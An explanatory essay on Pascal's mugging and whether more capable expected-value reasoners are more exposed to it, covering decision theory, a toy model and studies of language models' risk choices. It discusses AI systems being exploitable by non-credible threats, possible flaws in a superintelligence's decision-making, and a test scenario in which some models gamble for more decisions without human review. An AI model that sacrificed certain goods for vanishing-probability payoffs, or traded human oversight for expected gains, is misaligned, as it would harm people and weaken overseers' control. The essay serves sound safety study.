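# Whether more capable expected-value reasoners are more exposed to Pascal's mugging

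## Expected value, tiny probabilities and Pascal's mugging

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choices will lead to. In the usual version, an unarmed stranger asks for a small sum of money and promises or threatens something so enormous that even a minute chance that the stranger is honest seems to justify paying. The name also covers any wager, even one that no person offers, whose stakes are finite but so large that a tiny probability of them dominates the expected-value calculation. Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem in a blog post, *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned it into a short dialogue for an academic journal, *Pascal's mugging* (2009).

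Most people would keep their money, although under the standard theory of rational choice they should apparently hand it over. This raises the question of whether a more capable reasoner, one that can conceive of larger stakes, compute smaller probabilities and follow the theory more strictly, is more susceptible to such wagers or less.

### Expected value and expected utility

The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Hájek and Jackson illustrate this in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations* with a bet on a fair coin that pays $10 on heads and costs $1 on tails. The bet's expected value is half of $10 plus half of −$1, which is $4.50. Declining is worth $0, so someone who cares only about the money and values every dollar alike should take the bet.

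Few people value every dollar equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* repeats a 1738 example from the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, in which a lottery ticket costs 9,000 ducats and gives an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. The ticket's expected value is 10,000 ducats whoever holds it, but Bernoulli thought that a rich man could sensibly buy it and a pauper could not, because an extra ducat matters less to someone who already has many.

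Decision theorists therefore separate the quantity of a good from its utility. A utility function gives each outcome a number, and the agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by probability. Suppose that utility grows as the square root of wealth. Buying the ticket would lower the expected utility of someone whose whole fortune is 9,000 ducats from about 95 to about 71, so they should not buy it. It would raise the expected utility of someone with a million ducats from 1,000 to about 1,000.5, so they should.

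Expected utility theory does not require utility to be proportional to money, lives or days of happiness. Most contemporary theorists treat utility as a measure of an agent's preferences among gambles as well as outcomes. A utility function is bounded if all the utilities it assigns lie between two fixed numbers, and unbounded otherwise.

### The St. Petersburg game and Pascal's wager

Trouble with small chances of large prizes is older than the idea of utility, and helped to produce it. In the St. Petersburg game, which goes back to a problem that Nicolaus Bernoulli posed in 1713, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that takes n tosses, the player wins 2^n dollars. The probability of needing exactly n tosses is 2^−n, so every possible prize adds the same amount to the expected value:

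(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The sum has no upper limit, although every prize a player can win is finite. By expected value alone, any finite entry fee is worth paying, even though three players in four will win $4 or less.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* recounts, Gabriel Cramer proposed in 1728 that the value of money might grow only as the square root of the amount. If the prizes start at one coin, that makes the game worth about three coins. This solves the problem for money but not in general, because one can restate the prizes in units of utility. If the player instead wins something worth 2^n on their own scale, the expected utility is again infinite.

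Pascal's wager reaches a similar result with a single prize. In the *Pensées*, Blaise Pascal argued that one should wager on God's existence because the possible reward is infinite and the stake is finite. Any positive probability multiplied by infinity is still infinity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* describes two objections that rely on this infinite reward. The many-gods objection is that rival gods might offer infinite rewards for contrary beliefs, in which case the expected utilities tie. The second objection is that a person who tosses a coin to decide whether to wager for God has a one-half chance of an infinite reward, so the coin toss has the same infinite expected utility as the wager.

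Both difficulties change if the reward is finite, because halving its probability then halves its expected value. Pascal's argument can still work with a finite reward. Hájek and Jackson observe that the wager has only finitely many potential readers. Among those who give God's existence some positive probability, there is therefore a lowest probability, and a large enough finite reward would outweigh the stake even for the reader who holds it. Pascal's mugging also uses a finite reward.

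### Yudkowsky's case: short descriptions of vast numbers

In the 2007 version, a stranger demands five dollars. He says that if he doesn't get it, he will use magic powers from outside the Matrix (a computer simulation in which we all unknowingly live) to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people.

The notation is Donald Knuth's. One arrow is exponentiation, or repeated multiplication, so 3^3 is 27. Two arrows repeat the exponentiation, so 3^^3 is 3^(3^3), or 3^27, which is 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation, so 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents, 3^(3^(3^...)), containing 7,625,597,484,987 threes. A fourth arrow repeats the three-arrow operation. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, far too few to write out even 3^^^3 in ordinary digits, although the procedure for computing it fits in a few lines.

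This mismatch between the size of a number and the length of its description matters when an agent sets its priors, the probabilities it gives to hypotheses before taking the evidence at hand into account. Solomonoff induction, a precise version of Occam's razor, sets the prior of each hypothesis by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies it. This complexity penalty halves the prior for every extra bit (a single 0 or 1) in the program, so twenty extra bits divide it by 2^20, or 1,048,576.

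Yudkowsky (2013) points out in *Pascal's Muggle* that evidence can easily make up a loss of that size. Anyone who tosses a coin twenty times and records the results ends up believing in a sequence that had about a one-in-a-million chance beforehand. The penalty still looks severe in daily life, but it depends only on the length of the program, not on how long the program runs or how much memory it uses, and a short program can describe a world with an unimaginable number of people.

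The stranger's story is more complicated than it sounds in English. A full statement of it would have to include the physics of the outer world and the mind of the person running the simulation. For moderately large stakes this complexity is an adequate answer. A claim to control a googol lives (10^100) loses its force if the story takes more than about 332 bits to specify, because 2^−332 is roughly 10^−100. For larger stakes the answer soon gives out:

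| Lives claimed to be at stake | Bits needed to bring the expected number of lives down to one |
|---|---|
| 10^18 | about 60 |
| 10^100 (a googol) | about 332 |
| 10^(10^100) (a googolplex) | about 3.3 × 10^100 |
| 3^^^^3 | a tower of threes just one layer shorter than 3^^^^3 itself, multiplied by about 1.6 |

Any plausible account of the stranger's story takes fewer than a googol bits to write down. Replacing a googol with a googolplex makes the story only slightly longer, so a prior that penalizes length falls only slightly while the stakes grow enormously. The agent's choice then depends on the least credible possibilities it can imagine.

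### Bostrom's dialogue

In Bostrom's version, a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and offers to bring back double its contents the next day, then ten times. Pascal refuses, putting the chance that the man will keep his word at one in a thousand, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents. Pascal reasonably replies that the probability falls as the promise grows. The wallet holds 10 livres, and he thinks the mugger is much less likely to return with 20,000 livres than with 100.

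The mugger then offers utility instead of money. He claims to have magical powers from the "Seventh Dimension" that let him deliver any finite amount of it. Pascal's utility function is unbounded and linear in happy days, with no risk aversion or time discounting. Pascal assigns a probability of one in a quadrillion (10^15) to the mugger having these powers, and one in 10 quadrillion to the mugger having them and also keeping any promise he makes that night, however large. The 10 livres are worth one happy day to Pascal, so a promise of 10 quadrillion happy days, with an expected value of one day, would make the trade even. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, which is worth 100 days in expectation, for a net gain of nearly 100. Pascal wonders whether he has become confused about infinite values, but the mugger assures him that the powers are strictly finite, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

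Yudkowsky complained in 2013 that these numbers are too small to raise his problem. A thousand quadrillion is 10^18, and he would readily assign a probability below 1 in 10^18 to a random person having such powers. A complexity penalty shrinks probabilities exponentially, so the stakes must grow at least double-exponentially, as with a googolplex, to outweigh it.

The complaint is fair about the figures but does not fully answer the dialogue. Pascal becomes vulnerable when he names one probability for any promise before hearing what the promise is. That probability is a floor, so the mugger can promise a reward large enough to make paying the better bet in expectation. Pascal grants this floor himself in Bostrom's dialogue. In Yudkowsky's case, the prior creates something close to a floor, because it penalizes hypotheses for length and an enormous increase in the promise adds very little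 length. A prior with a leverage penalty might remove the floor, because it lowers a hypothesis's probability in proportion to the number of people the hypothesis says one can affect. Some philosophers would say that Pascal made no mistake in paying, because they accept fanaticism, the view that for any sure good and any probability above zero, some payoff is large enough to make a gamble at that probability better than the sure good.

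The reasoning applies even without a mugger. Hájek and Jackson point out that any passer-by might, with some tiny probability, be a benefactor who has the mugger's powers but hasn't said so, which implies that Pascal should give his wallet to strangers. They add that the strangers might equally punish him for it.

### Why the opposite outcome does not cancel the threat

Many people first reply that paying might be what causes the 3^^^^3 deaths. An early commenter on the 2007 post compared the threat to the possibility that typing a particular string of letters causes a disaster on another world. Nobody avoids typing the letters, because doing so is as likely to prevent the disaster as to cause it. Another commenter answered that people do what they say they will more often than chance. Others doubted that this holds for a being from outside the universe, or for a man who opens with an outrageous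 claim he stands to profit from.

The dispute over whether the evidence favours paying or refusing matters less than it seems, because tiny probabilities determine the choice either way. Let p be the probability that the people die if the agent refuses, and q the probability that they die if it pays. Refusing then leads to (p − q) × 3^^^^3 more expected deaths than paying. The five dollars can affect the decision only if p and q differ by less than about 1/3^^^^3. Two probabilities that agree to a million decimal places and differ at the next are still much too far apart. If q is larger, the agent must keep its money, and should give up almost anything else it has to avoid paying. Because the stakes are finite, the expected deaths are equal only if p and q match, unlike in Pascal's wager, where the infinite rewards of rival gods have equal expected value whatever their exact probabilities.

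Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, give the most careful version of the reply that the remote possibilities cancel out. They continue Bostrom's dialogue and add a stranger, who points out that another figure in the alley might reward Pascal with just as many happy days because he kept his wallet. On their account, the mugger's trick is to draw attention only to the remote possibilities that make paying look better. Every outlandish reward for paying is matched by an equally probable and equally large reward for declining, so Pascal may ignore both sets. They also argue that the request makes the mugger less credible, since a being with such powers would be unlikely to need a wallet.

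Their argument has the merit of leaving expected utility theory intact, and under it Pascal still cannot ignore small probabilities in general. The risk that one car journey adds to climate change still counts, because staying at home carries no matching risk. But the argument depends on the symmetry, which Hiller and Hasan defend by saying that Pascal, from his own position, has no reason to assign more expected value to one set than to the other. Their stranger concedes that if the totals were unequal, Pascal should perhaps accept the offer. Treating the totals as equal is reasonable enough for a person who has never written the probabilities down. Yudkowsky had in mind an artificial intelligence that insists on calculating them. For such an agent an exact tie would be a remarkable coincidence, and evidence that the mugger is lying would lower p without making it equal to q.

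### Ordinary decisions with high stakes

Large stakes alone do not make a decision a mugging. Yudkowsky came to regret the name "Pascal's mugging" because people began applying it to any high-stakes charitable appeal, whatever its chance of success. He thinks the flaw in Pascal's wager is its low probability, and that a high payoff is not evidence of a low probability. He also thinks the problem he had in mind should not arise in decisions about the ordinary physical universe, which has about 10^80 atoms within range of telescopes.

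Not every small probability is suspect. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people routinely prevent or insure against risks of about one in a million. Removing such a risk of death for each of ten million people saves ten lives on average, and its value is clear without an exotic theory. The post contrasts this with a 10^−20 chance of a payoff of 10^40, which few people would treat as equal to a certain payoff of 10^20, although the expected values are the same.

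It is hard to draw a line between those cases. Hájek and Jackson discuss an example from P. Kaczmarek in which a warlord holds a medicine that could save millions of lives. In exchange for someone's wallet, she will release the medicine if it snows in Los Angeles the following week. Hájek and Jackson call the chance of snow astronomically small, but still find it more reasonable to give the wallet to her than to Pascal's mugger.

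## The argument that capability increases exposure

In debates about Pascal's mugging, capability can mean the range of hypotheses an agent can consider, the accuracy of its probabilities, or the strictness with which it follows its decision rule. Exposure is how much an agent would give up for wagers of this kind, including wagers that it thinks of itself. The argument that more capability brings more exposure has six premises:

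1. More capable reasoners follow expected value more closely.
2. They can consider longer hypotheses, and so larger stakes.
3. As the hypotheses get longer, the probabilities these reasoners assign fall more slowly than the stakes rise.
4. Their utility is unbounded.
5. Their decision rule does not remove tiny probabilities.
6. If someone adds a defence from outside, the reasoner will discard it on reflection, when it examines its own values and decision rule.

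If all six hold, a more capable reasoner will give up more than a less capable one, and for less probable payoffs.

Only the premises about following expected value, considering longer hypotheses and discarding added defences involve capability. The other three describe features that an agent of any ability might have or lack. How fast its probabilities fall depends on its prior, whether its utility is unbounded depends on its values, and whether it counts tiny probabilities depends on its decision rule.

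*Tiny probabilities of vast utilities solutions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the underlying problem to three similar factors: the agent gives some probability to every possibility that its evidence does not strictly contradict, sets no limit on how good an outcome can be, and chooses by expected utility. The post compares this to an impossibility theorem, because each principle is attractive but together they lead to absurd results. Capability is not among the factors, so even a slow, ignorant agent that met all three conditions would have the problem. Anyone arguing that capability increases exposure therefore has to show that it pushes agents towards these conditions or makes the consequences worse for agents that already meet them.

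The argument also depends on the premise about falling probabilities. According to the same post, an agent that met all three conditions could still escape if its probabilities shrank fast enough as the stakes grew, although the probability functions that would do this look extreme and contrived.

Most proposed defences deny one of the premises. They include the leverage penalty, bounded utility and probability discounting, which treats probabilities below some threshold as zero. Other defences replace expected utility with a rule that penalizes risk, or with careful intuitive judgement.

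### Instincts that a machine might lack

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky raised the possibility that an artificial intelligence would be more vulnerable to the mugger than a person would. A person would laugh at the threat and act on the most likely explanation, that the mugger wants easy money. An AI that calculated its probabilities by a workable version of Solomonoff induction would have no separate common sense to make it reject the result. Unlike a human servant, who can notice that an instruction is foolish, an AI is not separate from the code it runs.

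Yudkowsky did not know what protects people from Pascal's mugging. He wondered whether he had an instinct against arguments that anyone could make, a dislike of plans that will very likely end in a loss, or a habit of ignoring very small probabilities. He asked whether an AI without these instincts could be exploited, and said he would rather doubt his own understanding of rationality than pay the mugger.

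He compares a human with a machine of one particular design, which does not show that a more capable machine is more exposed than a less capable one. He also did not come to think that every capable reasoner must be vulnerable. In *Pascal's Muggle* he blamed the obvious way of combining conventional decision theory with conventional views about probability, and he could see no better prior than one with both a leverage penalty and a complexity penalty. Under such a prior, the third premise would not hold.

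The blogger Scott Alexander made a similar case in 2015, while arguing that researchers could usefully study the design of advanced AI long before anyone could build it. He argued that someone could take over an AI that spanned a galaxy by making a threat with no credibility. Most people resist Pascal's wager even if they cannot find the flaw in it, but it is not clear how. Alexander thought that computers would lack this resistance unless their designers built it in, and that most quick fixes would open loopholes elsewhere.

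He made two claims about intelligence that seem to conflict. He wrote that the problem belongs to decision theory and is unrelated to intelligence, because a brilliant person could estimate the probability of God's existence and the badness of Hell very accurately and still have no protection from the wager. He also wrote that intelligence enables a person to do the calculation that favors taking the bet.

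The claims are consistent if the first is about whether an agent has the flaw and the second is about how much harm the flaw does. An agent that ignores probabilities below one in a trillion can calculate the expected value of paying the mugger and still refuse to pay, and so can a more intelligent agent with the same rule. An agent without such a rule will pay, but only if it can calculate the expected value. Intelligence therefore affects how much a flawed agent loses even if it does not cause the flaw, so "unrelated" is too strong.

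Even so, Alexander's second claim does not show that exposure keeps rising with capability. His remark explains why an agent that calculates may be more exposed than one that does not. But most schoolchildren can multiply, so some further ability would have to explain why a very capable calculator is more exposed than a moderately capable one. The obvious candidate is the range of hypotheses that an agent can consider.

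### A toy model

Suppose that there is exactly one hypothesis of each length, measured in bits. The hypothesis that is k bits long has a prior of 2^−k, so the priors are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and add up to one. If the hypothesis is true, the agent can save 2^(k²) lives by acting on it, at the cost of whatever else it would have done. The expected number of lives saved is

2^−k × 2^(k²) = 2^(k² − k)

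This number grows with k, so an agent always finds its best wager in the longest hypothesis it can consider:

| Longest hypothesis the agent can consider | Probability that it is true | Lives at stake | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 1/4 | 16 | 4 |
| 5 bits | 1/32 | about 34 million | about 1 million |
| 10 bits | 1/1,024 | about 1.3 × 10^30 | about 1.2 × 10^27 |

The three agents have the same prior, values and decision rule, and differ only in range. Each extra bit also multiplies the expected number of lives by a larger factor than the one before. Going from k bits to k + 1 multiplies it by 2^(2k), so an eleventh bit would raise it about a millionfold.

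Suppose each agent could instead save all of the roughly eight billion people now alive, for certain. An agent limited to six bits would save them, since its best wager is worth only about 1.1 billion lives in expectation. An agent that could consider seven bits would let them die for a 1 in 128 chance of saving about 560 trillion people.

The agent can reach these wagers without a mugger by going through the hypotheses it can consider. A mugger could at most save it the search. The probabilities in the table are also much larger than those in a real mugging, because the stakes grow so quickly with each additional bit. At 100 bits the probability is about 8 × 10^−31, and the wager is worth about 10^2980 lives in expectation.

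Considering a wider range of hypotheses raises an agent's exposure only if the stakes grow faster than the probabilities fall, utility is unbounded and the decision rule counts tiny probabilities. If the stakes were 2^k lives instead of 2^(k²), every hypothesis would be worth exactly one expected life, and a wider range would gain the agent nothing. If utility rose by one unit for each life saved, up to a limit of 1,000 units, the best wager would be the three-bit hypothesis, worth 64 expected units, and an agent that could consider a hundred bits would still choose it. If the agent ignored probabilities below 1 in 100, it would consider no hypothesis longer than six bits.

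The model does not show whether the agent with the widest range is making a mistake. Someone who accepts fanaticism could say that agent has found a better option than any the others could see.

### Whether capable agents follow expected value

The agents in the toy model always act on the calculation. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives several reasons to expect capable AI systems to behave similarly. Coherence theorems derive utility maximization from axioms about an agent's preferences. Competition may also favour agents that behave as if they were maximizing an objective, even if nobody designed them to. Reinforcement learning, the dominant method of training AI agents, gives them an explicit objective by scoring their actions with a numerical reward.

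Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examines the argument from coherence in detail. It starts from four axioms:

- **Completeness:** the agent can compare any two prospects, either preferring one or being indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if the agent ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
- **Independence:** if the agent prefers A to B, it still prefers A after someone mixes the same chance of C into both.
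- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when A is likely enough, and will keep B when C is likely enough.

An agent that satisfies all four axioms behaves as if it were maximizing expected utility. The argument is that an agent that violates an axiom is open to a money pump, a series of trades that the agent accepts one by one but that together are certain to leave it worse off. Developers and competition will tend to eliminate such weaknesses, so highly capable systems should end up satisfying the axioms.

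Bales points out that nobody has found a money pump for continuity. The closest example is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid any risk of some bad outcome, whether 10%, 0.01% or smaller. The trade may be unwise, but the agent gets a lower risk in return, so it is not sure to lose. Avoiding sure losses therefore does not require an agent to satisfy continuity, the axiom that deals with extreme probabilities. An agent that satisfied all four axioms could also still have a bounded utility function, so the argument from coherence does not support the fourth premise.

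Bales also doubts that capable agents will satisfy the other axioms perfectly. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. If Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Presumably the risk of exploitation is small in practice, or majority voting has benefits that outweigh it.

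Making an agent's preferences consistent also takes computation and effort. Applying expected utility theory in full to a detailed picture of the world is computationally intractable, and *Math for AI safety* treats the assumption of unlimited computing power as a serious drawback of the classical theory. The effort could instead go into improving the agent's knowledge, of finance for example, which might protect it better from real exploitation.

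Bales even considers that intelligence might make consistency harder. A more intelligent agent can draw finer distinctions and form preferences about them, which leaves more room for those preferences to conflict. Many nonhuman animals reportedly come close to satisfying the axioms, while humans violate them in various ways. Bales does not regard this argument as decisive, but if it is right, greater intelligence could make an agent follow expected utility less closely, contrary to the first premise.

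Bales still accepts that pressure for competence will probably push AI systems closer to expected utility maximization, especially in situations they are likely to meet. The argument about Pascal's mugging requires a stronger claim. A system can become excellent at engineering or trading without a consistent way of handling a probability of 10^−30, so ordinary competence gives little indication of what it would do with one. Experiments on language models can test the first premise more directly.

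### Capability as protection

A rival view is that capability protects an agent. A better reasoner may give the mugger's story a lower and more accurate probability, notice that he is lying, or foresee what will happen if it gives in.

Commenters on *Pascal's Mugging* disagreed about how much it helps to suspect a lie. One argued that a being who could kill a vast number of people for less effort than it takes to earn five dollars would do better to exaggerate its power and ask for six dollars, or ten. The commenter concluded that the exact size of the claimed number is irrelevant once it is too large for the victim to check or imagine. Another replied that someone who really could kill 3^^^3 people would have no need to exaggerate. Even near-certainty that the mugger is lying does not make the expected harm small. If the victim gives the threat a probability of only one in the square root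 of 3^^^3, the expected number of deaths is still the square root of 3^^^3.

Detecting lies therefore helps only if the probability of the claim falls at least as fast as the claimed stakes grow, which contradicts the third premise. Greater accuracy does not guarantee this, since a more accurate estimate might be higher than the old one. It is also unclear what accuracy means for probabilities this small. A commenter on *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities solutions* doubted that people can tell one in a trillion from one in a hundred trillion when both come from speculative models, and could think of no way to check an estimate of 1 in 10^(10^10).

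A capable agent may also see better uses for its money. Bales considers a stranger who offers infinite value in return for £100. The agent should compare paying with other ways of using the £100 to pursue infinite value, and paying is plausibly not the best of them, especially since the stranger may be lying. The same reasoning applies to enormous finite payoffs, and could protect an agent from most muggers. But if the agent keeps the £100 only to spend it on a more promising long shot, it has become better at choosing among such wagers without reducing its exposure.

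Foresight might give the agent a reason to refuse altogether. Another commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* pointed out that anyone who takes such threats seriously can be exploited by whoever names a big enough number, and that others would soon learn this. An agent that foresaw this could adopt a policy of never paying. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, suggest that an artificial general intelligence might even rewrite its utility function so that giving in no longer maximized it. This would contradict the sixth premise, because the agent's reflection would supply a defence instead of removing one. However, foresight gives the agent much less reason to ignore a wager it has found for itself than to resist other people's threats.

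Greater capability also might not remove the weakness. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, proposes that even a superintelligent system could have a lasting flaw in its decision-making that leads to obviously bad choices in adversarial situations. The flaw would do little or no harm in ordinary use, so training that rewarded ordinary performance might never expose it. Casper presents this as a hypothesis, which would be false if developers could rarely or never build highly capable systems with such flaws. Still, it gives reason to doubt that general success is evidence of immunity to Pascal's mugging.

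### Capability as irrelevant

The remaining answer is that capability makes no difference, because an agent's values and decision rule determine its exposure. This answer draws on Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which Miller and colleagues quote. The thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. If the same is true of decision rules, a highly intelligent agent might have bounded utility or ignore tiny probabilities, while a much less intelligent one might have unbounded utility and pursue every long shot it could understand.

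People who give this answer deny the first and sixth premises. They do not expect that becoming more capable would make an agent follow expected value more closely or discard its defences. Miller and colleagues accept the orthogonality thesis for an agent far more powerful than any other. They doubt it for an agent that has to care how others treat it, because such an agent might change its goals to influence them, and those changes would probably depend on its intelligence.

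The toy model counts against this answer because its agents have identical values and decision rules but very different exposure. One reply is that widening the range of hypotheses soon stops making a difference. The seven-bit agent is already willing to sacrifice everyone alive, so it has little more to give up when it can consider ten bits. In Yudkowsky's version of the mugging, an ordinary person can already consider stakes far larger than those in the model, yet most people who understand the threat would still keep their five dollars. The AI that Yudkowsky worried about could be more exposed than they are without imagining larger stakes, if it acted on the calculation more strictly and lacked whatever makes them stop.

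## What tests of language models show

Researchers can test the first premise, that more capable reasoners follow expected value more closely, by offering gambles to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models to predict text, then to answer questions and carry out tasks. They do not program the models to maximize expected value, so any tendency to do so must come from training.

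Some experiments test whether a model's choices between gambles match the utilities implied by its other choices, as expected utility theory requires. Others test whether the model picks the option with the largest expected amount of money or points. The second kind is better evidence of exposure to Pascal's mugging, because an agent with a bounded utility function could pass the first kind perfectly and still turn down every mugger.

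### Preferences among outcomes and lotteries

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, ran the first kind of test on 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property, and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer. Because the answers varied, they treated the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that a model picks x over y is then

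Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. If the two means are equal, the model picks x half the time. If they differ by exactly the amount under the division sign, it picks x about 84% of the time.

The researchers then offered the models lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. This gave each lottery its own utility, which they compared with the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. For an expected utility maximizer, the two are equal. The average gap between them shrank as models became more capable, both for these lotteries and for events whose probabilities the models had to judge themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 was close to the average over the individual candidates who might win.

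Mazeika and colleagues measured capability by accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. For events without stated probabilities, the correlation between accuracy and the gap was about −0.68, a clear trend that still leaves more than half of the variation between models unexplained. The largest models also had circular preferences in fewer than 1% of sampled triples.

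One objection is that answers to hypothetical questions may not predict behaviour well. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, a study from the research organization Rethink Priorities, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that models' stated preferences correlate only weakly with what they do as agents, and that models can often tell when someone is testing them. They also chose measures that need no fitted utility function, because they think existing research does not support a single stable utility function across models. Research on people gives another reason to be cautious about fitting one. In the 1970s psychologists found that people often choose the safer of two bets but set a higher selling price on the riskier one, an inconsistency that a utility function fitted to choices alone would miss.

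The method is also too imprecise to detect vulnerability to Pascal's mugging. A 10^−15 chance of any of the 500 outcomes would change a lottery's expected utility by far less than the measurement error, so the method could not distinguish a model that ignored such chances from one that counted them in full.

Mazeika and colleagues also found that models' utility often rose with the logarithm of the quantity of a good, such as the number of lives saved, so that each tenfold increase added the same amount. Suppose that a model with this utility function can save ten lives for certain, or take a one-in-a-million chance of saving N lives and otherwise save one. The gamble has the higher expected utility only if N is more than 10^1,000,000, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But a logarithm has no upper limit, so 3^^^^3 lives would be more than enough. The fitted curves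 cover only the quantities that the researchers asked about, and a model might treat vast numbers differently.

### Successive generations of models

Mikaelson and colleagues ran the second kind of test. They measured each model's certainty equivalent for a gamble, which is the sure amount the model treats as equally good. The gamble paid 20 tokens (an invented currency) with a probability of one half and otherwise nothing, so a certainty equivalent below its expected value of 10 tokens indicates risk aversion. The researchers offered sure amounts from 5 to 15 tokens as the alternative, each 50 times.

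Among OpenAI's full-size models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The last figure amounts to perfect risk neutrality, because the sure amounts rose in whole tokens and a model that gambles when offered 9 but accepts 10 has a switching point of about 9.5. The trend was less regular among the smaller models. GPT-4.1 mini was slightly risk-seeking at 10.02, and GPT-5.4 nano was more risk-averse than its predecessors at 7.06. By GPT-5.6, all sizes were within half a token of neutrality.

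The researchers think this is because newer models increasingly settle such questions by calculating the expected value and choosing the larger number. Rewording a question doesn't change the result of the calculation, which would explain why the newer models' choices also varied less with wording. Older models came closer to neutrality when they saw all the sure amounts together or had to explain their reasoning first, both of which make the calculation easier.

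The newer models differed in more than their arithmetic. Mikaelson and colleagues compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families, using realistic scenarios as well as tokens. They had two other language models classify the explanations behind 13,538 choices that went against expected value. Most of the older models stated the expected value in at least 93% of these cases and rarely got it wrong, but then let some detail of the scenario overrule it. Newer models did this less often. Even among choices that followed expected value, the share of explanations that never engaged with the scenario rose from the older model to the newer in all seven families, and from 35% to 93% in the GPT family.

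This is better evidence for the first premise than an improvement in arithmetic would be. The older models could already multiply, but the newer ones acted on the result more often. The researchers acknowledge that the explanations may not reveal the cause of a choice, but the choices changed in the same direction. The newer model departed from expected value less often in six of the seven families, all except GLM, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

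### The effect of training models to reason

A newer model usually differs from an older one in size, data and training, so comparing generations cannot show which of these matters. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) offers better evidence on this. It compares the choices of 20 models and 360 people, on variations of three pairs of gambles, with those of an imaginary agent that always maximizes expected payoff. Among the leading models, those trained to reason at length had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with this agent, and conversational models had correlations below 0.5. The correlation for people was only 0.14, probably because the researchers picked gambles on which people are known to depart from expected value.

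The open models allowed a more direct comparison. A conversational version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, behaved like the other conversational models, while a version trained for mathematics behaved like the reasoning models. Larger models tended to behave more like the imaginary agent than smaller ones did, but Ge and colleagues conclude that training in mathematical reasoning is a key difference between the two groups.

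Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, compared models that write out their thinking before they answer with models that do not. Thinking made choices more consistent with the four axioms behind expected utility theory, including continuity, the one for which nobody has found a money pump. They then looked more closely at Qwen3-4B, a small model by current standards. With thinking on, it switched from a sure amount to a gamble almost exactly where the gamble's expected value became higher. It treated each additional unit of money as equally valuable and took stated probabilities nearly at face value.

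Figures from *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) also suggest that a model need not be large to follow expected value strictly. They give the proportion of trials in which each model chose a gamble over a sure amount:

| Model | Gamble had the higher expected value | Gamble had the lower expected value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 53.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.5% | 10.8% |
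| Kimi K2.5 | 94.3% | 10.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 97.2% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.9% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 99.9% | 0.2% |

An agent that always followed expected value would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the second. GPT-5-nano, a small, cheap model, came closest to those scores, ahead of the larger and newer GPT-5.2.

Not every study finds this pattern. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) reports that models' choices resembled those described by prospect theory, the leading psychological account of how people's choices under risk depart from expected utility. How strong the resemblance was depended on how the scenario was worded. Ge and colleagues found that wording had a similar effect on conversational models but very little on reasoning models, so the studies may disagree partly because they tested different kinds of model.

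The results support the first premise for one kind of capability, the ability to reason step by step. They also show that a small model can follow expected value strictly without being able to consider an unusually wide range of hypotheses, whereas the argument about Pascal's mugging requires the two to increase together. Such a language model would resemble the agent in the toy model that was limited to a few bits.

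### Models that depart from expected value

The clearest exception among recent models is Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Mikaelson and colleagues found it strongly risk-averse in six of thirteen realistic scenarios, while most other models were close to risk-neutral in nearly all of them. In one scenario, an AI system could either be allowed to make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, or take a gamble with equal chances of 80 and 10. Opus 5 noted that the gamble had a much higher expected value, 45, but chose the guaranteed 14, giving as a reason that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake. Even when the guaranteed number was raised to 34, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol calculated the same expected value and chose the gamble.

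Opus 5 therefore shows that a capable model can decline to maximize a given quantity, but not that the model rejects expected utility. An agent that cares little about autonomy, or cares about the trust it might lose, could choose the 14 because that option has the higher expected utility.

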